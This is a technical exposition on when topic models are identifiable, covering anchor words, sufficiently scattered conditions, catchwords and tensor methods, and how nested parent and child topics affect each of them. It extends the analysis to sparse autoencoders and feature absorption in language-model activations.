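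These tests used only articles with a single category label, so they provide little evidence about nested topics. The synthetic tests in the longer paper were even further from nesting. The researchers used a vocabulary of 1,000 words and set about half the entries of A to zero at random, so for any two topics, roughly 250 words occur in the first but not the second. When a child topic inherits its parent's vocabulary, no words occur in the parent but not the child. In these synthetic tests, AnchorFree recovered the topics in every trial, with up to 30 topics. The anchor-word methods succeeded in 3% of trials with ten topics and in none with fifteen or more.

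### Sufficiently scattered documents

Chen, He and colleagues apply the same condition to W in *Learning Topic Models: Identifiability and Finite-Sample Analysis*. The points are now documents, positioned by their topic shares, and the hull of these points must contain the sphere. If A also has full column rank, the original topics are the corners of the smallest region that encloses the documents' expected word frequencies.

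The condition does not depend on which words the topics use, so topics can inherit vocabulary without violating it. Suppose a collection includes documents with 70/30 and 30/70 mixtures of each pair of topics in the running example. No document is wholly about baseball, but the full baseball topic, (0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0), is the only one that gives the smallest region. Using the residual topic instead would make the region larger.

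Nested use violates the condition. The sphere touches the side where sport's share is zero, so the collection must contain documents that use baseball or hockey without sport, and under nested use no document does.

If A and W are both sufficiently scattered, the factorization is unique even without a rule for choosing the smallest region, according to a theorem in *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024). This theorem does not apply under either kind of nesting.

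Chen and colleagues estimate the topics using LDA with a prior that makes every combination of topic shares equally likely. A document's expected word frequencies are then equally likely to fall anywhere in the region between the topics. A larger region spreads this probability more thinly, so the smallest region that fits the documents has the highest likelihood, at least when documents are long. LDA fitted this way should favor a child topic that contains as much of its parent as the documents allow, whereas an anchor-word algorithm returns the residual.

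Under the weaker assumption, Chen and colleagues bound the error for documents of n words by a multiple of √(log(max(n, d))/n), where d is the number of documents. Adding documents of the same length does not improve this bound. Under separability, more documents do reduce the error, because the algorithm only has to find the right words or documents. Without separability, it has to estimate the boundary of a region from points that sampling error has scattered on both sides of it.

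Checking whether a matrix is sufficiently scattered is NP-complete in general. Chen and colleagues propose drawing random points on the sphere and testing whether each one lies in the hull. Nesting allows a simpler check, because the condition fails if every document that uses one topic also uses another.

### Catchwords and nearly pure documents

A *catchword* is more frequent in one topic than in any other, but it may occur in all of them. Bansal, Bhattacharyya and Kannan (2014), in *A provable SVD-based algorithm for learning topics in dominant admixture corpus*, recover topics from catchwords under these assumptions:

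- Every document has a dominant topic with a share of at least α, and no other topic has a share above β.
- For every topic, some minimum fraction of the documents give it a share of at least 1 − δ.
- Every topic has a set of catchwords with a combined probability of at least p₀. Each catchword's probability in any other topic is at most ρ times its probability in this one.
- The constants satisfy β + ρ ≤ (1 − δ)α, α + 2δ ≤ 0.5 and δ ≤ 0.08.

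A parent can have catchwords even when its children inherit its whole vocabulary, because each child also has words of its own, which leave less probability for the parent's words. With α = 0.45, δ = 0.02 and β = 0.1, the inequalities limit ρ to at most 0.98 × 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.341, so each of the parent's catchwords can be at most about 34% as frequent in a child as in the parent.

The limit is always below 50%, because (1 − δ)α is. The running example therefore fails, since baseball gives "game" and "team" half the probability that sport gives them. If baseball were (0.18, 0.12, 0.7, 0) and hockey were (0.18, 0.12, 0, 0.7), both words would be catchwords with a ratio of 0.3. The parent needs only a few words that are less common in all its children, as long as those words together are frequent enough in the parent.

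A mixture parent can never have a catchword, because an average of the children's probabilities cannot exceed the largest of them.

The algorithm, TSVD, clusters documents by their dominant topics and then looks for the purest documents in each cluster:

1. Split the documents into two halves. Use the first half to choose a frequency threshold for each word.
2. In the second half, replace each word's frequency with zero if it is at or below the threshold and with a fixed positive number if it is above.
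3. Reduce the resulting matrix to K dimensions with a singular value decomposition, and cluster the documents.
4. In each cluster, find the words that are markedly more frequent than in any other cluster. These are the catchwords.
5. Average the documents in which the catchwords are most frequent. The average is the estimate of the topic.

The threshold matters because a word's frequency can vary more within a topic than between topics. Bansal and colleagues give the example of "run", whose frequency might be anywhere from 1% upward in sports articles but at most 0.5% in other articles. Clustering on raw frequencies could split sports articles into two groups, whereas a threshold near 1% keeps them together.

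On synthetic documents generated from topics in conference papers, TSVD's average error was less than half that of RecoverKL, the anchor-word method of Arora and colleagues. On documents based on newsgroup posts, the two methods' errors were about equal. TSVD's theorem also requires each catchword to be frequent enough to stand out in a single document. For any permitted constants, this means more than 10,000 expected occurrences in a document wholly about the topic, so the theorem's conditions are far from those met in practice.

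Nested use conflicts with two of the assumptions. An article that is 0.4 sport and 0.6 baseball requires β to be at least 0.4. With α and δ as before, the parent's catchwords could then be at most about 4% as frequent in a child as in the parent. The second conflict is more basic. Some documents must be at least 98% baseball, which nested use rules out unless sport's share can be tiny. If the purest baseball articles were 0.8 baseball and 0.2 sport, the last step would average them and return (0.36, 0.24, 0.4, 0), which puts 60% of the topic's weight on sport's words instead of 50%.

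The related assumptions in Awasthi and Risteski (2015), *On some provably correct cases of variational inference for topic models*, do worse under nesting. They also include a dominant topic in each document, but they require the words that any two topics share to have very little probability in either. If children inherit their parent's vocabulary, all of the parent's probability is on shared words. Another assumption, that the presence of one topic barely changes the probability that another is present, conflicts with nested use.

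### Three words at a time

Another approach counts triples of words instead of pairs. Let T(i,j,l) be the probability that three words drawn at random from the same document are i, j and l. If every document has a single topic, and topic k has probability p(k), then

T(i,j,l) = Σₖ p(k) A(i,k) A(j,k) A(l,k).

This determines the topics if they are linearly independent, even without anchor words. In the running example, suppose each document is about a single topic and each topic accounts for a third of the documents. Let M be the matrix of joint probabilities that the first two words are a given pair and the third is "game" or "inning". The ordinary co-occurrence matrix is Q = ADAᵀ, where D is diagonal and each diagonal entry is 1/3. M has the same form, except that each diagonal entry is multiplied by the probability that its topic produces "game" or "inning". That probability is 0.6 for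 sport, 0.8 for baseball and 0.3 for hockey.

Multiplying M by the pseudoinverse of Q gives a matrix whose eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues are the topics. The nonzero eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3. Because they differ, their eigenvectors are unique up to scale, and the one for baseball is (0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0). The method therefore recovers the full child topic despite its inherited vocabulary. The residual model also fits these documents, but it treats every baseball article as an even mixture of two topics, which the single-topic assumption rules out.

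Anandkumar and colleagues extended this approach to documents with several topics, provided that the topic shares follow a Dirichlet distribution. Corrections based on single words and pairs then bring T into the same form. But Bansal and colleagues point out that a Dirichlet distribution makes the shares essentially uncorrelated. In fact, a larger share for one topic always lowers the expected share of every other topic. Suppose that half of all articles are about finance, a quarter are 0.4 sport and 0.6 baseball, and a quarter are 0.4 sport and 0.6 hockey. Sport's average share is 0.2 overall but 0.4 in articles about baseball, which no Dirichlet distribution allows. (A root topic that every document uses could still fit one, if its share varied in the right way.)

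For correlated topics, the triples follow a *Tucker model*, which has a term for every combination of three topics and is not identifiable without further assumptions. Fu, Huang and colleagues mention one such assumption, that each run of two or more consecutive words comes from the same topic. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* (2025) relies on separability and the sufficiently scattered condition, so inherited vocabulary becomes an obstacle again if that condition applies to A.

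*Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering* (2026) shows that for the simpler form of T, nonnegativity can guarantee a unique answer in some cases where the usual conditions on the factors' dimensions do not. This helps most when the factors contain many zeros, but inherited vocabulary removes zeros.

Triples also require much more data. With the 14,943-word vocabulary of the *New York Times* collection, there are about 223 million ordered pairs of words and 3.3 trillion ordered triples, and most triples would never occur.

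### How each condition chooses a factorization

The table compares the conditions. Its last column shows which version of an inherited-vocabulary child each method returns when its assumptions about the documents hold. If the full child violates a method's conditions, the column shows the version that satisfies them in the running example.

| Condition | Inherited vocabulary | Nested use | Child returned |
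|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor words | Violates it | Compatible if the parent's share varies enough | Residual |
| Subset-separability | Violates it | Compatible if the parent's share varies enough | Residual |
| Sufficiently scattered words | Violates it | Compatible if R has full rank | Residual |
| Expansion | Violates it | Compatible if the parent's share varies | Residual |
| Sufficiently scattered documents | Compatible | Violates it | Full |
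| Catchwords and nearly pure documents | Compatible if the children dilute enough of the parent's words | Violates it | Full |
| Nearly disjoint vocabularies | Violates it | Violates it | None guaranteed |
| Triples of words | Compatible | Usually violates it | Full |

None of these conditions changes which factorizations fit P. When several fit, each condition selects one by adding an assumption about the words or the documents. In the three-part collection from earlier, the baseball and hockey topics can each contain any share of sport from zero to 0.6. If both contain the same share s, the area of the triangle between the topics is proportional to (1 − s)², while the determinant of W is proportional to 1/(1 − s)²:

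| Sport's share of each child | Area between the topics, relative to the residual model | Determinant of W |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 1 |

Making the topics as compact as possible therefore makes W as spread out as possible. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Vu Thanh and Gillis, 2026) shows that this equivalence holds in general for exact data. With noise, the two criteria can give different results. In the paper's tests on hyperspectral images, a strong penalty on the volume of the materials' spectra reduced one spectrum to zero, while a strong reward for the volume of the abundances assigned each pixel to a single material.

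Huang and colleagues minimize the determinant of R, which gives s = 0, while Chen and colleagues minimize the area between the topics, which gives s = 0.6. Neither method recovers the topics that generated the documents, which have s = 0.5. If the collection also had one article entirely about baseball and another entirely about hockey, the smallest triangle would give the original topics.

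## What real corpora show about anchor words

One theoretical reason to expect anchor words in real text is that, in a large vocabulary, unrelated topics should each have some words that almost never occur in the others. Ding (2015), in *Learning mixed membership models with a separable latent structure*, proves this for topics drawn independently from the same Dirichlet distribution.

A Dirichlet draw gives every word some positive probability, so no word is strictly exclusive to a topic. Ding therefore allows near-anchors. A word is a near-anchor for a topic if its probability in every other topic is at most λ times its probability in that one, and A is λ-approximately separable if every topic has a near-anchor. With V words, K topics and a Dirichlet concentration parameter β₀ between 0 and 1, the probability that A is λ-approximately separable is at least

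1 − K c₁ exp(−c₂Vβ₀) − K exp(−Vp).

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, and p is the probability that a single word meets a stricter version of the condition for a given topic, with λ/4 in place of λ. The proof uses a standard method of drawing from a Dirichlet distribution: draw an independent gamma-distributed number for each word, then divide each number by the total. The numbers are independent before the division, so each word is a separate chance for the topic to get a near-anchor. Both subtracted terms shrink exponentially as the vocabulary grows.

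To see whether ordinary vocabularies are large enough, Ding took the dimensions of five text collections and drew 1,000 random matrices for each, with β₀ and λ both set to 0.01:

| Collection | Words | Topics | Matrices approximately separable |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS conference papers | 12,419 | 50 | 100% |
| Wikipedia | 109,611 | 50 | 99.9% |
| Twitter | 122,035 | 50 | 100% |
| *New York Times* | 102,660 | 100 | 99.6% |
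| PubMed abstracts | 141,043 | 100 | 99.9% |

The topics are random, and only the dimensions come from real text. Fitted topics have anchor words less often. Arora and colleagues found them for only about 80% of the topics they had fitted to *New York Times* articles.

The result also depends on β₀. A small β₀ concentrates each topic on a few words. At 0.01, only about 4% of words have more than the average probability of 1/V in a given topic. For small λ, the chance that a word is a near-anchor for a given topic is approximately

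β₀ × λ^(β₀(K−1)) × Γ(β₀K) / Γ(1+β₀)^K,

where Γ is the gamma function. With the *New York Times* vocabulary and 100 topics, this gives an average of 19 near-anchors per topic. With 200 topics the average is 0.3, so most topics would have none. Lowering β₀ to 0.002 would raise it to about 90. Ding notes that some software uses 0.01 by default and that other packages recommend about 200/V, which is 0.002 here, so the choice between two ordinary settings can decide whether 200 random topics are separable.

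### Why inherited vocabulary breaks the argument

Inherited vocabulary makes the topics dependent, so the proof no longer applies. Suppose each child's distribution is a mixture of its parent's distribution, with weight s, and a fresh Dirichlet draw, with weight 1 − s. Every word's probability in the child is then at least s times its probability in the parent. If λ is less than s, the parent has no near-anchor, however large the vocabulary. In the running example of sport, baseball and hockey, s is 0.5, while Ding's simulations set λ to 0.01. The children can still have near-anchors from their own draws.

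Ding's result does cover the topics of hierarchical LDA, including the root, because that model draws parents and children independently.

### A test for anchor words

An analyst can also test the assumption on a particular collection. The test in *On the Testability of the Anchor-Words Assumption in Topic Models*, by Freyaldenhoven, Ke, Li and Montiel Olea, starts from an exact condition on P. Let P′ be P with each row scaled to sum to one. If P cannot be reproduced with fewer than K topics, it has a separable factorization with K topics if and only if there is a V by V matrix C such that CP′ = P′ and:

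- no entry of C is negative, and no diagonal entry is above 1;
- the diagonal entries sum to K;
- no entry is larger than the diagonal entry in its column.

Each row of C describes one word as a weighted average of all the words, including itself. An anchor word can represent itself, with a diagonal entry of 1, and the other words can then have diagonal entries of zero. In the earlier example with "401k", "puck" and "year", the rows of C are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). The diagonal sums to 2, the number of topics.

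In the harder sport example, baseball favors "game" and hockey favors "team". All four words are corners, and a corner is never an average of other points, so every diagonal entry of C must be 1. The diagonal then sums to 4 instead of 3, so no suitable C exists.

These constraints are linear, so a linear program can check them when P is known. With real documents, the test statistic is the smallest possible distance between CP̂′ and P̂′, where P̂′ contains the observed word frequencies with scaled rows and C satisfies the three constraints. (The distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries.) Sampling error makes the statistic positive even when anchor words exist, so the test needs a critical value. The ideal one is the worst case over all separable models, which is too hard to compute. Freyaldenhoven and colleagues use a simulated bound instead:

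1. Fit a model with K topics and anchor words to the documents.
2. Find the matrix C for the fitted model.
3. Simulate many collections of the same size from that model, and measure how far C moves the sampling errors in each one.
4. Take the 95th percentile of these distances as the critical value, and reject the assumption if the statistic exceeds it.

The simulated distances provably approximate the right distribution for any fixed separable model as documents get longer, but this does not guarantee a 5% false-rejection rate in a finite collection. In simulations, the rate was between 0 and 5%.

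The test is less likely to detect that anchor words are missing when the vocabulary is larger. With four topics and 1,000 documents of 10,000 words each, it rejected every model without anchor words when the vocabulary had 10 words, but only 42% of them when it had 100. Freyaldenhoven and colleagues connect this to Ding's work on how random topics come closer to being separable as the vocabulary grows. For a vocabulary of thousands of words, a failure to reject would therefore be weak evidence for anchor words.

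### Which kinds of nesting the test can detect

Because the documents depend on A and W only through P, Proposition 1 of Freyaldenhoven and colleagues follows directly. If the true topics lack anchor words but some separable model gives the same P, no valid test at the 5% level can reject the existence of anchor words with probability above 5%.

Detection is therefore impossible in the running example, where the residual model is separable and gives the same P. It is also impossible whenever one of the parent's words has the smallest ratio in every child. Only re-weighted inheritance, where different children reduce the weight of different words, can justify a rejection.

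A parent topic that is a mixture of its children can't be detected either, because the model without it gives the same P, and in that model the words that belong to only one child are anchor words.

The separability assumption can't be tested when there are only two topics. Every document's expected word frequencies lie on a line between the two topics, and we can extend that line in both directions until some word's probability reaches zero. A different word reaches zero at each end, so the endpoints are two topics that each have an anchor word. A collection whose only topics are a parent and one child is therefore always consistent with the assumption.

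With three topics, the documents lie on a plane. If there are four words, the possible word distributions form a tetrahedron, and the plane usually cuts it in either a triangle or a quadrilateral. The corners of a triangle are always separable topics. In the harder sport example, the plane cuts a quadrilateral, with these corners:

| Word | Corner 1 | Corner 2 | Corner 3 | Corner 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
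| game | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| team | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| inning | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| puck | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.33 |

Corner 1 is sport, and corners 2 and 3 are the residual children. Every word occurs at two corners. One topic has no anchor word, whichever three corners we choose as topics.

But a rejection does not show that topics are nested. If each pair of topics among politics, economics and law shares two words, one split 70/30 between them and the other 30/70, the six words form six corners. No separable model with three topics then fits, even though none of the topics is a parent of another.

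### The Federal Reserve transcripts

Freyaldenhoven and colleagues applied the test to 148 transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. The transcripts date from 1987 to 2006, when Alan Greenspan was chairman. They split each transcript by hand into a discussion of economic conditions and a discussion of monetary policy, and chose the number of topics using Bing and colleagues' method.

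| | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Terms in vocabulary | 200 | 150 |
| Average words per document | 2,309 | 853 |
| Topics | 4 | 5 |
| Test statistic | 0.4938 | 0.6401 |
| Critical value (5% level) | 0.6310 | 0.6038 |
| Anchor words | Not rejected | Rejected |

These figures are from the 2025 version of the paper and match those in the December 2023 version. (One sentence in the 2023 version swaps the two conclusions, which the later version corrects.)

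The fitted topics followed this pattern. In the economic discussion, one topic had the anchor word "foreign" and another had "recovery", and the topics' shares rose and fell with events such as recessions. The policy topics were harder to tell apart. One had the anchor words "range" and "target" and another had "basis point", but both seemed to be about the target interest rate. Two more, with the anchor words "sentence" and "announce", were about how the committee communicates its decisions.

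Pairs like these could be children of a common parent that use its vocabulary in different proportions, which is the kind of nesting the test can detect. But the test assumes the number of topics is correct, and the method that chose five topics relies on anchor words. If the policy discussion had more than five topics, the test could reject a five-topic separable model even if every true topic had an anchor word. The test statistic was also only 6% above the critical value. In simulations based on the policy transcripts, the test wrongly rejected 3.7% of separable models and detected about 71% of the non-separable ones.

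### Catchwords and nearly pure documents

In 2014, Bansal and colleagues checked their weaker assumptions on four collections. They fitted topics by Gibbs sampling, 20 for the 20 Newsgroups posts and 50 for each of the others. They counted a document as having a dominant topic if one topic's share was at least 0.4 and no other share exceeded 0.3, and as nearly pure if one topic's share was at least 0.95.

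| Collection | Documents | Dominant topic | Nearly pure | Topics with catchwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS papers | 1,500 | 56.6% | 2.3% | 96% |
| *New York Times* | 30,000 | 63.7% | 8.5% | 98% |
| PubMed abstracts | 30,000 | 62.2% | 5.1% | 78% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 13,389 | 74.1% | 39.5% | 85% |

Catchwords, which need only be more frequent in one topic than in any other, were common. A topic's catchwords made up an average of 5% to 7% of the words in documents where that topic had the largest share.

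To find them, Bansal and colleagues grouped the documents by their largest topic and looked for words that were frequent in one group and at least 2.3 times as frequent there as in any other. They compared documents near the top of each group's range. The running example would fail this check if its articles were long and each had a single topic, because "game" and "team" are only twice as frequent in sport as in baseball or hockey. The high rates in the table therefore suggest that few of the fitted topics were parents whose children used all their words this heavily. But Gibbs sampling fitted a flat list of topics, which may not have included the broad parents.

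Nearly pure documents were much less common, especially among the NIPS papers. About 35 of those papers (2.3%) were nearly pure, so at least 15 of the 50 topics had none, although the theorem of Bansal and colleagues requires some for every topic. The newsgroup posts averaged about 260 nearly pure documents per topic. The posts are also shorter, averaging 160 words compared with 1,023 for the papers, and a short text has less room to change subject.

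### A looser meaning of "anchor word"

Some recent papers on hierarchical models use "anchor word" in a different sense. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Topic Modeling via Anchor Word Clustering and Path Guidance* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes AP-HTM, a neural model that represents words and topics as vectors and gives a word a high probability in a topic when their vectors align. In this paper, a topic's anchor word is its most probable word. The model combines the vectors of a topic and its anchor word to link the topic to a more general one at the next level.

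AP-HTM had the highest score in seven of nine comparisons with seven other hierarchical models. The table gives its scores, with the best competing score in brackets:

| Collection | Coherence within topics | Coherence between parent and child | Topic uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS | 0.162 (0.147) | 0.053 (0.054) | 0.786 (0.765) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.329 (0.307) | 0.174 (0.164) | 0.857 (0.844) |
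| Wikitext-103 | 0.295 (0.255) | 0.145 (0.147) | 0.825 (0.797) |

Coherence measures how much more often topics' leading words occur together than they would by chance. When Liu and colleagues removed the step that uses anchor words to link levels of the topic hierarchy, coherence between parent and child topics on 20 Newsgroups fell from 0.175 to 0.165.

These results are not evidence of separability. Every topic has a most probable word, so the model would find an "anchor word" for each topic in any collection. In the running example, the anchor word for sport would be "game", although baseball and hockey use it too. The model also computes word probabilities with a softmax function, which never gives exactly zero, so no word is exclusive to a topic. The scores suggest that a representative word can help organize a hierarchy, which does not require the word to be absent from other topics.

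### Anchor-word algorithms on newsgroup posts

The group names in the 20 Newsgroups collection form a known hierarchy. They include rec.sport.baseball and rec.sport.hockey, so the collection is close to the running example. Bansal and colleagues ran RecoverKL, one of the anchor-word methods of Arora and colleagues, on these posts with 20 topics. They measured its perplexity on new posts; lower perplexity means a model predicts the words better. RecoverKL scored 2,431, slightly worse than their own method's 2,390.

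*A New Anchor Word Selection Method for the Separable Topic Discovery* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports results for FastAnchorWords on the collection with 100 topics. It compares them with results for LDA and for the paper's own method, SoftClique, which looks for a set of words that rarely occur together. The average coherence of each topic's ten leading words was −900 for FastAnchorWords, −895 for LDA and −875 for SoftClique, where higher is better. These scores are suspiciously low, because by the paper's formula they imply that most pairs of a topic's leading words never occur in the same post, which is hard to believe of LDA topics built from common words.

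Neither experiment directly tests what happens to nested topics, because perplexity and coherence do not show whether a method found a sport topic or removed "game" and "team" from baseball. The collection is also less suitable for such a test than its labels suggest, because it has no group for sport in general, so the parent topic has few documents of its own. If each post used only its own group's topic, the 20 groups would account for all the expected frequencies, and sport would not have a separate corner. A better test would use a collection with articles about sport in general as well as about baseball and hockey.

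Arora and colleagues found three baseball-team topics in the *New York Times*. All three kept general words such as "run", so the algorithm had not moved this vocabulary entirely into a general baseball topic.

Evidence is also limited on whether algorithms choose rare or specific words as anchors. SoftClique should favor rare words, because it compares how often pairs occur together without adjusting for how common each word is. But He and colleagues first removed stop words and words that appeared in fewer than 150 documents, which reduced the newsgroup vocabulary from 61,188 words to 1,935, so neither their method nor FastAnchorWords could choose a very rare word. In the test on news articles described earlier, FastAnchorWords chose words such as "slipping" and "strangled", which do not name a subject.

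In the Federal Reserve transcripts, one topic in the economic discussion had 13 anchor words, none of them among its five most probable words. They included "wage", "labor" and "unemployment rate", but also "example" and "hear". In the policy discussion, however, the anchor word "asymmetric" was one of the five most probable words in its topic.

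## Pure examples when features are nested

The text counterpart of the pure-pixel assumption assumes that W, instead of A, is separable, so every topic has a *pure document* devoted entirely to it.

Pure documents sit at the corners of the region that encloses all the documents. As Chen and colleagues put it, recovering A then means finding the right K documents.

How often real collections meet this condition is debatable. *Assigning Topics to Documents by Successive Projections* (2021) fits a model to 2,246 Associated Press articles and finds one with an estimated 0.999 share for a single topic. *The SCORE normalization, especially for highly heterogeneous network and text data* (2022) argues that anchor words are the more reasonable assumption, particularly for long documents. Bansal and colleagues' counts fit that view, since nearly pure documents were far more common among newsgroup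 posts than conference papers.

### What nested use does to pure documents

Suppose that a collection has two topics, sport at (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) and an inning-only topic at (0, 0, 1, 0), over the words (game, team, inning, puck). No document is more than half inning-only. Three of the documents have inning-only shares of 0, 0.2 and 0.5, which gives these expected frequencies:

- (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0)
- (0.48, 0.32, 0.2, 0)
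- (0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0)

The second document is a weighted average of the other two, so the first and third are the extreme documents. The first is the sport topic, and the third is the full baseball topic from the running example. A method that looks for pure documents would return these two topics, so its child topic, baseball, would include the words of its parent, sport. An anchor-word algorithm would return sport and inning-only from the same collection, with the parent's words removed from the child.

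The algebra is the earlier subtraction run backwards. If the parent has word distribution a and shares u, and the child has b and v, then

au + bv = a(u − δv) + (b + δa)v.

The new parent shares u − δv cannot be negative, so δ can be at most the smallest ratio of the parent's share to the child's among documents that use the child. Here that ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1. Adding all of a to b gives (0.6, 0.4, 1, 0), which rescales to (0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0). The child topic therefore depends on which documents are in the collection. Adding an article with an inning-only share of 0.8 would change it to (0.12, 0.08, 0.8, 0).

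Swapping words and documents also swaps parent and child:

| | Anchor words | Pure documents |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix that must be separable | A | W |
| Nesting that violates the condition | Inherited vocabulary | Nested use |
| Topic left without an example | Parent | Child |
| What the method does to the child | Subtracts the parent | Adds the parent |

With two topics, each possible factorization is a line segment that contains all the documents. The documents above span the segment from sport to baseball, and the longest permitted segment runs from sport to inning-only. Assuming pure documents selects the shorter segment, while assuming anchor words selects the longer one. Gillis and Rajkó explain that the factorization is unique only if these segments are the same, which for two topics means that both A and W are separable.

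Two child topics can make the pure-document method fail, just as they can with anchor words. Suppose we add a puck-only topic, and each document has at least as much of the sport topic as of either child. An article comparing baseball with hockey could then be one third sport, one third inning-only and one third puck-only. It lies outside the triangle formed by sport, full baseball and full hockey, because every point in that triangle is at least half sport. If the collection also contains documents at the triangle's corners, the documents' mixtures form a shape with four corners, so no three-topic model can give each topic a pure document.

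### From documents to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer it represents a token by a list of numbers, the token's *activation*, and each position in the list is loosely called a neuron. Under the *linear representation hypothesis*, the activation h is a sum of feature directions:

h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M.

Each direction dₖ stands for something the text might be about, and the strength zₖ measures how much of it is present. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that the strengths are nonnegative and that only a few are above zero for any one input. In their example, a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon would have features for tennis, for each player and for an event in England. (They study embeddings, which represent a whole text by one list of numbers, but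 the sum has the same form.)

This resembles P = AW, with the following counterparts:

| Topic model | Activations |
|---|---|
| Document | Token |
| Word | Neuron |
| Topic | Feature |
| Topic's word distribution | Feature's direction |
| Topic share | Feature's strength |
| Anchor word | Neuron that only one feature uses |
| Pure document | Token with one active feature |

Researchers usually look for the features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that learns a dictionary of directions and writes each activation as a sum of a few of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2025) alter LDA so that each draw from a topic contributes a short vector instead of a word, and a document's embedding is the sum of these vectors plus noise. When the contributions are small and numerous, the most probable explanation of an embedding minimizes the squared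 error plus a penalty on the total strength, which is the objective of a common type of sparse autoencoder. The derivation assumes that the topics' total strengths are independent given the document's mixture. It also assumes a uniform Dirichlet prior on the mixtures, which allows a child topic to occur with its parent but does not make that pairing more likely than any other.

The analogy fails in three places. The first concerns anchor words. Directions can have negative entries, so we can subtract any amount of one direction from another. In the geometric picture, the outer segment ended where a word's probability reached zero, but activations have no such boundary. Peng and colleagues show that if a child feature is active only when its parent is, we can replace the child's direction d_c with d_c − λd_p for any λ ≥ 0 and add λ times the child's strength to the parent's strength, without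 changing the sum or the set of inputs on which each feature is active.

Features can also outnumber neurons. Peng and colleagues train dictionaries with up to 131,072 directions on embeddings of 3,072 numbers, so at most about one feature in 43 could have its own neuron. Most of the theorems for topics require linear independence, which these directions cannot have either.

Pure examples carry over better, but an algorithm can find them only if they are extreme. Activations have no fixed total, so an activation is extreme if its direction is not a nonnegative combination of the others. Suppose three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). A token with the first two features has activation (1, 1), and a token with the first and third has (0, −1). These sum to (1, 0), so a pure example of the first feature is not extreme. The same thing happens whenever activations surround the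 origin. Subtracting their average, a common step before analysis, guarantees that they do.

### A parent and a child in two dimensions

The smallest nested example avoids all three problems. Let the parent's direction be (1, 0) and the child's (0, 1). The child never occurs without the parent, so the only activations are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the child has no pure example. A search for pure examples would return the two extreme directions, which are the parent and parent-plus-child.

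A preference for sparse explanations leads to the same answer. Suppose that 30% of tokens contain the child and the rest contain only the parent. With all directions scaled to length one, the two dictionaries compare as follows:

| Dictionary | Active features per token | Total strength per token |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1.0 | 1.12 |

Both reproduce every activation exactly. The second needs only one feature for a token that contains the child, so a penalty on the number of active features is smaller for it. A penalty on total strength is also smaller.

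*A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that the child's direction can also include just part of the parent's. Reconstruction stays perfect if the child's direction becomes (δ, 1), for any δ from 0 to 1, and the parent's strength falls to 1 − δ when the child is present. The number of active features drops only when δ reaches 1, but total strength on those tokens is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises. A penalty on strength therefore favors every increase in δ. The result is feature absorption, in which the parent's own unit does not activate on tokens that contain the child.

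All of this depends on how strong the parent is relative to the child. If the child can be many times stronger than the parent in a token, a folded child would contribute more of the parent than the token contains, and the parent's strength would have to be negative. Peng and colleagues allow such tokens, which is why their λ can subtract the parent from the child but cannot add it. A token with parent strength 0.01 and child strength 1 is almost a pure example of the child, even though the parent is active.

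The same problem arises in several general results. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proves that under a penalty on total strength, an optimal dictionary never contains two features with different directions if one is active only when the other is, as "labrador" is with "dog". Features that each occur alone in at least one example can form a stable dictionary. A larger dictionary does not help, because with enough units it is optimal to give each distinct direction in the data its own unit. Here those directions are (1, 0), for "dog" alone, and (1, 1), for "dog" and "labrador" together.

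Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, approximate an autoencoder's error by a sum over features. Each feature's weight is the probability that it occurs alone times its average squared strength when active. A nested child has a weight of zero, so a dictionary could leave it out without increasing the approximate error. (The approximation is meant for features that rarely occur together, which is a poor description of a parent and child.)

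Measurements of trained models closely resemble the two-dimensional example. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, represent each concept by the average of its examples' activations in vision and language models. The cosine similarity between a child concept, such as "dog", and its parent, such as "mammal", averages about 0.72, compared with 0.71 between (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the two-dimensional example. The child-minus-parent difference is roughly orthogonal to the parent, and the differences for two siblings have a cosine of about −0.30.

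These figures are good evidence that the average activation for a child contains its parent, but weaker evidence that the difference between the child's and parent's vectors is a separate feature. If a parent's vector is close to the average of its children's, the differences sum to nearly zero, so they must be orthogonal to the parent on average, and siblings' differences must tend to point away from each other. With four children and differences of equal length, the average cosine between siblings' differences would be −0.33.

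Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed that language models represent hierarchies through orthogonality. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a post responding to an earlier version, reports the same pattern almost everywhere, including where it should not appear. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) argues that the hierarchical geometry is real, but that it follows from which words occur near each other and does not require exactly orthogonal directions.

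### Recovering the child

Information beyond the activations can separate the child from its parent. One source is *matched differences*. Subtracting a token that contains only the parent from one that contains both gives (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1), the child's direction. This assumes the two tokens agree on everything except the child. If the parent's strength were 1.2 in the token with both and 1 in the token with only the parent, the difference would be (0.2, 1).

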